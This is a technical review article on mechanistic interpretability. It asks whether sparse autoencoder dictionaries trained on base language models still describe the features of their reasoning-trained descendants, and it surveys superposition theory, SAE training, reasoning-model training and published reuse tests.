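# New features in reasoning models and the limits of reused feature dictionaries

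## Background: features, dictionaries and reasoning models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work on the inside. Researchers try to explain the numbers that a network computes between input and output in terms a person can follow. With large language models, a common first step is to break those numbers down into entries from a long learned list, called a "dictionary". Ideally, each entry stands for one thing that the model represents, such as French text or a mention of dogs. Since 2024, developers have also trained many language models further to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Each of these reasoning models began as an ordinary base model, for which a dictionary may already exist. The extra training changes the network's weights, which changes the numbers that the dictionary describes.

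### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Researchers usually study activations in the residual stream, which works as a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it this way. The sum starts as the token's initial embedding, and each layer computes an output from the current total and adds it to that total. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It has 1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, according to *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin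 and colleagues, 2026).

Single entries of that vector mean little, because none of the residual stream's axes is special. If we rotated the whole stream and adjusted the surrounding weights to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Neurons inside the layers do have special axes, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but they are often no easier to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

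Most of the field therefore works from the linear representation hypothesis: a property of the input corresponds to a direction in activation space, which may point anywhere. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation on input $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is the strength of property $j$ in that input, and $w_j$ is the direction for that property. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A feature, on this picture, is a property that the model represents internally, usually as a direction.

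The formula doesn't require people to have a word for the property. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) were reluctant to restrict the term "feature" to concepts humans can understand. They gave the example of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, which might pick up a chemical regularity that nobody initially understands. A model trained to reason at length could also learn to represent something unfamiliar, but whether any does is an empirical question.

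The hypothesis may have exceptions. Some models appear to represent days, months and years as circles in a two-dimensional plane, which no single direction can capture. This evidence is contested, because correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer can also produce a circle, as Shi and colleagues note.

### More features than dimensions

A space with 1,536 dimensions has room for only 1,536 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more properties than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular, in which case the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. The features then interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active as well. This interference stays small if features are sparse, meaning each is present on only a few inputs.

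Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in toy networks, one of which had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers considered it very unclear how far such results carry over to full-sized models.

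A still smaller case from Shi and colleagues can be checked by hand. Take two independent features $f_1$ and $f_2$, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and store both in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of 1 means that the first is on, −1 means that the second is on, and 0 is read as neither. The reading fails only when both are on at once, which happens with probability $p^2$. The share of each feature's variance that this reading recovers is

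$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

or about 99% when $p = 0.01$. A purely linear readout never gets above 50%, however rare the features are. So a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to read a property off the activations) can do badly on a property that the model does represent.

### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is roughly right, the feature directions exist but nobody knows them in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that estimates these directions from a large sample of activations. It rebuilds an activation $x$ with $d$ entries from a few directions in a list of $n$, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. The notation below follows *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024).

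The encoder comes first:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

It subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, compares what is left with $n$ learned patterns (the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$), adds a bias to each score, and sets every negative result to zero. The output $z$ is the sparse code, a list of $n$ numbers of which training makes nearly all zero. Each position in the list is a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

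$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions, and each active latent contributes its own column, scaled by its value in $z$. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values, so it is lower for an explanation with a few active latents than for one with many. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Sparsity is essential because, with more directions than dimensions, the same vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, and the penalty favours those with few active latents.

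Bricken and colleagues applied this version to the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail.

The L1 penalty has a known defect. Training can lower it by shrinking every active latent a little without changing which ones are active, and the reconstruction then comes out too weak. It also controls the number of active latents only indirectly, through trial and error with $\lambda$. The TopK version that Gao and colleagues adopted removes the penalty and fixes the number outright:

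$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. A TopK dictionary with 16 million latents was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. In large dictionaries, many latents tend to die, meaning that they stop activating altogether. Up to 90% died in runs without countermeasures, compared with 7% in the 16-million-latent dictionary. Its encoder started as a transposed copy of the decoder, and an extra loss term trained the dead latents on the leftover error. *Llama Scope* (2024), a public collection of dictionaries for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, also uses TopK.

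Researchers commonly measure the quality of a reconstruction by dividing its squared error by the error of always guessing the average activation. This ratio, the unexplained variance, is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than the guess. A more demanding test is to replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the model and measure how much worse the model predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with their 16-million-latent dictionary, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. A dictionary can thus leave out a lot even on the model it was trained on, so researchers should compare any shortfall on a reasoning model with that baseline.

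A latent is not necessarily a feature. The loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, and it gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more, whether or not the model uses that variation. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE in which 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. They also report that SAEs whose directions hardly moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Good scores on these evaluations are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

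To label a latent, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active. A person or a language model then writes a description, such as "Arabic text", of what those texts share and other texts lack. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that researchers can check the description by having a language model mark which texts in a further set contain the concept, then comparing its marks with the latent's values on those texts.

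### How reasoning models are made

One route is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model receives a problem with a known solution and writes several attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the token choices in successful attempts more likely. Nobody grades the steps in between. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way, directly from a base model and with 16 attempts per question. The method scores each attempt against its siblings,

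$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$. If 4 of the 16 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Over the course of training the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The model's use of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", also rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" often marks backtracking, where the model drops one line of reasoning to try another. It was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI take this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. But the team also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at about step 8,200, which made the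 answers much longer and may explain some of the spike. Because word counts measure only the output, they can't show whether the model has acquired a new internal feature or started to use an old one more often.

The other route is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to predict, token by token, worked solutions written by a strong reasoning model. DeepSeek-AI made six such models, the R1-Distill series, by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples. A distilled model learns to imitate text that it might seldom have produced unprompted, whereas an RL-trained model learns from its own attempts.

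DeepSeek's flagship models are very large, so most interpretability studies use smaller open pairs of base and reasoning models. The standard choice for studying reinforcement learning alone is the series that Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) released with *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models, without first fine-tuning them on worked solutions, and gave a reward of 1 for an answer that matched the reference and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B was trained after the base stage with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Qwen's model card (*QwQ-32B*).

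| Reasoning model | Starting model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B | Distillation |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 32B | Qwen2.5-14B and 32B | Distillation |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Distillation |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 32B | Qwen2.5 of the same size | Reinforcement learning |
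| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |

The middle column is easy to get wrong. The two smallest R1-Distill models descend from Qwen2.5-Math, which was already specialised in mathematics, so comparing them with plain Qwen2.5 would mix the effects of that specialisation and of distillation. Much better comparisons are possible at 32 billion parameters, where one base model has a distilled, an RL-trained and a mixed descendant, all three of which Venhoff and colleagues compare.

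### Steering and ablation

A latent that is active whenever a model writes "Wait" may have no influence on whether the model writes it. Researchers test this by intervening on the activations while the model runs.

Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activation, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. When Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, steered a distilled model along one such direction, it wrote at extreme length about the question "What is 5-1?". Ablation takes something away, typically by setting a latent to zero. In the same study, ablating latents that were active on reasoning words such as "Wait" sharply lowered the distilled model's scores for producing those words, and left the base model's scores almost unchanged. (The latents came from a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once.)

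Steering and ablation both have limits. Strong steering can push activations to values that never occur in normal use, so a direction that changes the model's behavior when steered may not ordinarily have that effect. A weak ablation effect may only mean that other parts of the network carry the same information. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a single neuron that detects French text raised loss by 8% in a 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

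Building a dictionary involves collecting billions of activations and labelling thousands or millions of latents, and a dictionary fitted at one layer covers only that layer. When a base model is turned into a reasoning model, researchers can avoid repeating this work by keeping the old dictionary frozen (unchanged) and applying it to the new activations. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B produces vectors of the same length as Llama-3.1-8B, so a *Llama Scope* dictionary can turn them into a list of active latents with the old labels. Those labels may not fit the reasoning model, however, so it is unclear whether the dictionary can still be trusted.

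## Theory: how a frozen dictionary can fail when the model changes

Whether an old dictionary still fits a reasoning model depends on what the extra training changed. "New feature" can mean at least four things:

- The model uses a new direction, along which the base model's activations carried no information.
- An old direction has a new role. It is active on the same text as before, but later layers respond to it differently.
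- Old features appear at new times or in new combinations, while each keeps its direction and its role.
- The base model had the feature all along, and the old dictionary missed it because the dictionary was too small or its training text seldom contained the feature.

Only a new direction adds to what the model can represent at the layer being studied. The other changes can be mistaken for a new direction, or the usual measurements can miss them.

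### A new direction without a short code

A frozen dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions, so a weighted sum of its entries can usually represent even a direction that was absent from its training data. Some of the *Llama Scope* dictionaries, for instance, have eight entries per dimension. But an SAE only produces short codes, which use few entries at a time, and the old dictionary may not have a short code for the new direction.

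Suppose that the old dictionary contains three perpendicular entries of length 1, called $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and that the reasoning model starts to use the direction

$$v = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + e_3}{\sqrt{3}}$$

which also has length 1. Take a token whose activation is exactly $v$. If the code may contain only one entry, the best choice is any one of the three, with a weight of $v \cdot e_1 = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. That recovers one third of the activation's energy (its squared length) and loses two thirds. A second entry cuts the loss to one third, and a third entry cuts it to zero. But the code then lists three old concepts, each at a strength of 0.58, and nothing in it shows that the model now uses the combination as a unit. If we add $v$ itself to the dictionary, one entry with a weight of 1 is enough.

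Real SAEs typically allow dozens of entries, so the loss can appear somewhere less obvious. In a TopK dictionary, the three entries for $v$ take up two more places than a single entry would, which pushes the two weakest latents out of the code. In an SAE with activation thresholds, the reconstruction can even miss $v$ completely, because none of the three latents switches on if each must score above 0.6.

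The encoder is also frozen, and it may fail too. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the usual kind of encoder, which applies one linear map and one nonlinear function, can't recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions. The encoder may therefore miss a short code even when one exists.

The three-concept reading of $v$ may also be correct. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the directions of a first one and found that many latents broke down into simpler ones. A latent for "Einstein", for example, split into latents including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The paper explains such compounds with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can cover these with six latents,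 two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one is active per object. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary even though the model has only six features. In the example above, the L1 penalty is proportional to 1 for the single entry $v$ and to $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ for the three old entries. A dictionary trained afresh on a reasoning model could therefore gain a latent for $v$ merely because three old features now occur together more often.

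### Why averages hide the loss

Suppose that $v$ appears on 1 token in 1,000, that all tokens have equal energy, and that the unexplained variance is 0.20 on all the other tokens. If the code loses two thirds of $v$, the mean becomes

$$0.999 \times 0.20 + 0.001 \times 0.667 \approx 0.2005$$

which nobody would notice. And this assumes that $v$ makes up the token's whole activation. If it accounted for a tenth of the energy, and the dictionary handled the rest as usual, the mean would be about 0.20005. For the mean to reach even 0.21 in the original example, $v$ would have to appear on about 1 token in 47.

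Good average reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary covers a model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed this on artificial activations whose true features were known. The activations were built from 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and four types of SAE were given the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three types only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Twenty active features is a lot for 100 dimensions, so these shares may not carry over to models with thousands of dimensions.

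Korznikov and colleagues found that near-random SAEs like those Shi and colleagues describe explained 79% of the variance in real activations, against 85% for fully trained SAEs. So a frozen dictionary could explain most of the variance in a reasoning model's activations even if few of its directions matched that model's features. A large rise in the error does show that the dictionary no longer fits the activations as well. Errors on individual tokens are more informative than the mean error because they make a rare loss easier to see.

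### An old direction with a new role

An SAE rebuilds the activation $x$ at one layer, and nothing that happens in later layers enters its reconstruction error. Write $g$ for everything the model does between that layer and its output, and suppose that reasoning training changes only $g$. On the same text, the activations at the layer are then identical to the base model's. The same latents are active at the same strengths, and the unexplained variance stays exactly the same. But the effect of a latent with direction $d$ and strength $z$, which is

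$$\Delta = g(x) - g(x - z\,d)$$

can be completely different, because $g$ is different.

A latent might have the label "two statements conflict". The base model might use its direction to predict words such as "however", while the reasoning model might use it to start redoing a calculation. The old dictionary would reconstruct the direction perfectly in both models. The label would still correctly describe when the latent is active, but it would not describe the latent's new effect in the reasoning model.

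Labels have this weakness even when the model stays the same, because researchers usually write them from the texts that activate a latent. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often a latent's triggers match its effects in two of Google's Gemma-2 models in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They projected each latent's direction onto the vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it most favours. A latent's input score is the share of its strongest activating tokens that are on this list, and its output score measures how much amplifying the latent promotes tokens from the list. Few latents scored high on both. One that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero, while one that promoted "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) likewise found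 that labels based on activating texts better predicted what activates a feature, while labels based on its outputs better predicted its effects, often by wide margins. Combining the two kinds improved both predictions.

A latent can also have different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for the next token changed. The changes for a given latent rarely all pointed the same way. For latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, the effects more often stayed within a few output directions. For latents tied to operations, such as copying an earlier word, the effects were mostly scattered, presumably because the right output depends on the word to be copied. Many features that researchers look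 for in reasoning models, such as one for checking a step, would also be operations. To show that such a latent has a new role, a researcher would have to compare its effects in the two models across many contexts, since a single prompt could be misleading.

Some evidence suggests that further training gives old parts of a model new roles. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small older model, on mathematical tasks it initially did badly. At each stage they traced the circuit for a task, meaning the components that contribute most to the answer and the connections between them. The connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components. This makes new roles plausible in reasoning models, but the study examined whole components, such as attention heads, rather than directions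 in a dictionary.

### Old features at new times and in new combinations

Even a complete list of active latents may not show a change in their timing. Suppose that in a long text, a latent for equations and a latent for doubt are each active on 10% of tokens. In the base model the two are unrelated, so the doubt latent is active 10% of the time on the token right after one where the equation latent is active. In the reasoning model, it is active there every time. Both models use the same latents equally often and at the same average strength, and their reconstruction errors need not differ. The change might matter a great deal to how the model reasons, but we can detect it only if we track the order in which latents are active, as well as which ones are active and how often.

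New combinations of features on the same token, by contrast, can raise the reconstruction error. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data in which certain features never occurred together, although each of them occurred with others. The SAEs didn't reliably recover the features when tested on the missing combinations. To check whether the encoder was at fault, since it had adapted to the combinations in its training data, they replaced it with a slower method that searches for the best code for each activation separately. This method recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true directions, but it still fell short with the directions that the SAE had learned, so the main fault lay in the dictionary.

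An old dictionary could reconstruct a reasoning model's activations poorly even if the model has only combined old features in new ways. The reconstruction error alone doesn't show whether the model has done this or learned a new direction.

### Features that the old dictionary missed

A larger dictionary for the same model usually contains some latents that a smaller one lacks. To identify them, Leask and colleagues moved latents one at a time from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Some made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already covered the same information. Others improved it, and these tended to be latents with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. The model was the same throughout, so a feature's absence from an old dictionary doesn't show that the old model lacked it.

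The training text also matters. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary for Qwen2.5-7B on educational web text and tested it on specialised text. They trained a second, small SAE with 1,024 latents to predict the first one's errors on each kind of specialised text, and added the two outputs together.

| Text | Variance explained by the original dictionary | With 1,024 added latents |
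|---|---|---|
| General web text | 71.9% | 71.7–71.9% |
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |

The additions also raised the average number of active latents on the specialised texts by about five, from roughly 50, which accounts for some of the gain. Still, the drop from 71.9% to 57.1% occurred in an unchanged model, which is a reason for caution when applying a web-text dictionary to long mathematical reasoning. A useful check is to run the base model on the reasoning model's transcripts and apply the old dictionary to its activations. If the error is just as high, the dictionary was already inadequate for that kind of text.

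Rare features are the most likely to be missing. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that activations really are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, ordered from the most to the least common. Under some further conditions, they prove that a near-optimal dictionary with $m$ entries recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active and $C$ is a constant. In words, a feature is safe if it is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features that rank below the dictionary's capacity. Now imagine a feature that a base model uses on 1 token in a million and its reasoning descendant uses on 1 in 1,000. A new dictionary could easily contain it and the old one lack it, although only its frequency has changed.

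### Why one model has many dictionaries

Even for the base model, what a dictionary contains depends partly on the SAE's random starting values, which the discussion so far has ignored. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in those values, and counted a latent as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other SAE. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared. For smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and even with nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

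Other results are less discouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and on average a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and had little individual effect on the model's predictions. Together, though, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, even though each SAE described that region with different latents. A single latent without a match is thus weak evidence of a new direction in the model. The evidence would be stronger if the new latents covered a region that the old ones, as a group, did not.

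Even a fixed dictionary may not settle which latents are active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder has a rival that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. The worked example shows how this can happen. Once the dictionary contains $v$ as well as $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and codes may have three entries, $v$ has two perfect codes: itself, or the three old entries. To rule this out, the dictionary $D$ must roughly preserve the length of every sparse code $z$:

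$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

where $\delta$ is small and $z$ may have up to twice the usual number of active entries, since it stands for the difference between two codes. The enlarged dictionary fails this test, because the difference between its two codes for $v$ has a positive length and $D$ maps it to zero. In Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues found that the matched entries of separately trained TopK dictionaries were fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But for a given activation, the latents active in both SAEs made up only about 40% of those active in either.

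Theorists disagree about how much of this instability is inevitable. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) guarantees full recovery of the true features only when they are so sparse that two are almost never active together. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic. They prove that if activations are exact sparse sums of sufficiently varied features, no other dictionary can describe them as efficiently. Their theory predicts that common features survive changes of dictionary size and training data, and they tested this on two models that turn texts into single vectors for search and comparison. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text overlapped by 26–59%. They have not yet tested the residual stream of a model that writes text, which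 most studies of reasoning models examine.

The mismatch between a base model's dictionary and one trained afresh on its reasoning descendant therefore needs to be compared with the mismatch between two dictionaries trained on the base model alone. If that baseline is already 70%, as it is for Llama 3 8B, a similar figure for the reasoning model is not evidence of new features. Keeping the old dictionary frozen avoids this problem because the same latents are used for both models, but those latents are still only one of many sets that could have been learned from the base model's activations.

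## Reuse tests: applying an old dictionary to a further-trained model

A reuse test applies an SAE trained on one model, unchanged, to a modified version of that model. Researchers have run such tests on chat models, models tuned for code or mathematics, compressed models, and a small model after a short run of reinforcement learning. The original SAE usually still worked well, but it failed badly in one case. None of the tested models was a long-reasoning model like those in the R1-Distill series.

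### Two measures

Most tests report one or both of these numbers:

$$U = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}, \qquad \Delta L = L(x \leftarrow \hat{x}) - L(x)$$

$U$ is the unexplained variance, where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. $U$ has no upper limit, because a reconstruction can be worse than guessing the average. $\Delta L$ is the rise in the model's loss when the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ replaces the activation $x$. The loss is the average negative log of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, so a rise of 0.15 means that this probability falls by about 14% on a typical token.

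The two measures can disagree because $U$ counts all variation in the activations, while $\Delta L$ counts only what the later layers use on the test text. Both need a baseline, which can be the same SAE's score on the original model or the score of a new SAE trained on the modified model. Both are also averages, so they can hide the loss of a rare feature.

### Chat, code and mathematics models

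In 2024, interpretability researchers trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of several small models, each at a middle layer, and swapped them. The swap worked for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. When the base SAE's reconstructions replaced the activations of Mistral's chat version, the model predicted text almost exactly as well as it did with the chat SAE, though the base SAE needed more active latents. That would happen if a few latents were no longer enough to represent some directions, but a slight general shift in the activations could also explain it.

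The swap failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ by an unusually large amount. Even in the successful cases, the old SAE reconstructed a few activations, less than 1% of the total, very badly. These had an unusually large norm (length) and mostly belonged to the start-of-text token and early line breaks. The researchers left them out of most averages because errors on them spread to later tokens.

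The comparison was also an easier test than it looks, because both SAEs were trained on general web text and similar sources, so both could lack a feature that the chat model uses only in conversations. On about 50 answers written by Mistral's chat version, both SAEs reconstructed activations worse than on general text, by similar amounts.

Later that year, another group applied existing base-model SAEs to a version of Mistral-7B tuned on mathematics and a version of Gemma 2B tuned on Python code.

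| Model | Active latents per token | Unexplained variance | Loss rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 83 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned on mathematics | 90 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2B, base | 54 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2B, tuned on Python | 85 | 11.27 | 4.21 |

On the tuned Gemma model, the squared error was 11 times that of guessing the average. On the tuned Mistral model, unexplained variance rose by almost a third but the rise in loss hardly changed, so what the dictionary no longer captured made little difference to the model's predictions on this text. However, the text was the general material on which the SAEs had been trained, so the mathematics model was not tested on mathematics.

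Comparing the activations of the original and tuned models takes little compute and would have predicted both results. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. The Gemma comparison also spanned two rounds of training, because the Python model was trained from the chat version. Even so, about 10% of the sampled Gemma latents were active on much the same tokens as before, with correlations above 0.8.

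### Compressed and diffusion models

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights in the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. They compared the old SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models. In the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma, the old SAE left 13.3% of the variance unexplained and the new one 11.7%. But the old SAE raised the loss less, by 0.11 compared with 0.17 for the new one. The new SAE had a clearer advantage on the output of the MLP block, where it left 25% unexplained and the old one 37%. These results are weak evidence about new features, because pruning removes connections and doesn't teach the model anything.

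Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, in *DLM-Scope*. Such a model writes by filling in masked tokens over many steps instead of going from left to right. They trained SAEs on the model's base and instruction-tuned versions at six depths, then inserted both kinds into the tuned version. The two kinds performed almost identically at the first five depths. At the deepest, layer 27, the base SAE raised the loss more, especially on the tuned model's own answers. That fits the idea that further training mostly changes the layers closest to the output. But the answers in this test were only 30 tokens long, and a reasoning model may write thousands.

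### Tests closer to reasoning training

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, then applied the original model's SAEs to both versions on the same 100 held-out examples. At layer 22, the activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.968, but the SAE latent values had a similarity of only 0.708. Layers 7 and 13 changed less, with latent similarities of 0.894 and 0.909. Three other kinds of fine-tuning gave the same pattern.

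Chopra concludes that the similarity of the raw activations masks a large divergence. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.968 differ by about 25% of their length, and a change of that size can push many latents over or under their activation thresholds even if it is meaningless. To interpret the result, we would need to know how much the latents change when random noise of the same size is added to the activations. Chopra also compared latents, not reconstructions, so the old dictionary may still have described the new activations well using a different set of latents.

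*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test on a reasoning model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code problems for 250 steps. They used a frozen SAE trained on the base model's activations on educational web text. They then ran the same solutions through the models from before and after reinforcement learning, and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and its SAE reconstruction. On mathematics, the similarity fell from 0.957 to 0.932 or 0.940, depending on the training algorithm, and on code it fell from 0.952 to 0.945 or 0.949. Of the 1,000 latents that were active most often before reinforcement learning, 94–97% were still in the top 1,000 afterwards.

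Cosine similarity makes the decline, which the researchers call modest, look smaller than it is. A reconstruction with cosine similarity $c$ misses at least $1 - c^2$ of the activation's squared length. On mathematics, that minimum rose from roughly 8% to 13% in the worse case. The squared length also includes the average activation, which an SAE can supply through its fixed offset. If the average made up half of the squared length, for instance, the unexplained variance would have risen from about 17% to 26%.

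The experiment has other limits as a test of reuse. The training method used the SAE to give extra credit to tokens whose latents resembled those in correct solutions, which may have kept the model's activations within what the dictionary could represent. The base model apparently wrote the test solutions, so they would lack any kind of step that only the trained model writes. The overlap figure covers only the most common of the 65,536 latents, and a new feature would be easiest to miss among the rare ones. The model also never became a strong reasoner. After training with one of the two algorithms, it solved one of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

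Nobody seems to have published $U$ or $\Delta L$ for a base model's dictionary on a model like R1-Distill. Without this central measurement, we can't say how well old dictionaries work on long-reasoning models. *Llama Scope* assesses its dictionaries on fine-tuned models, but it appeared in October 2024, before R1-Distill-Llama-8B existed. The Llama Scope team released separate SAEs for that model in February 2025, according to the *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries. Both the old and new dictionaries are public, so a researcher could run the base model and R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same reasoning transcripts and score both sets of SAEs on each model.

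### Three repairs

If an old dictionary turns out to fit badly, researchers can fine-tune it, add latents to it or replace it.

| Repair | Scale in a published case | Old labels | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the old SAE | 5 million tokens | Need rechecking | Which latents had to change |
| Add latents for the leftover error | 1,024 new latents | Stay attached to the same directions | What the old SAE left out |
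| Train a new SAE | 108–800 million tokens | Lost | The new model's latents, with no link to the old ones |

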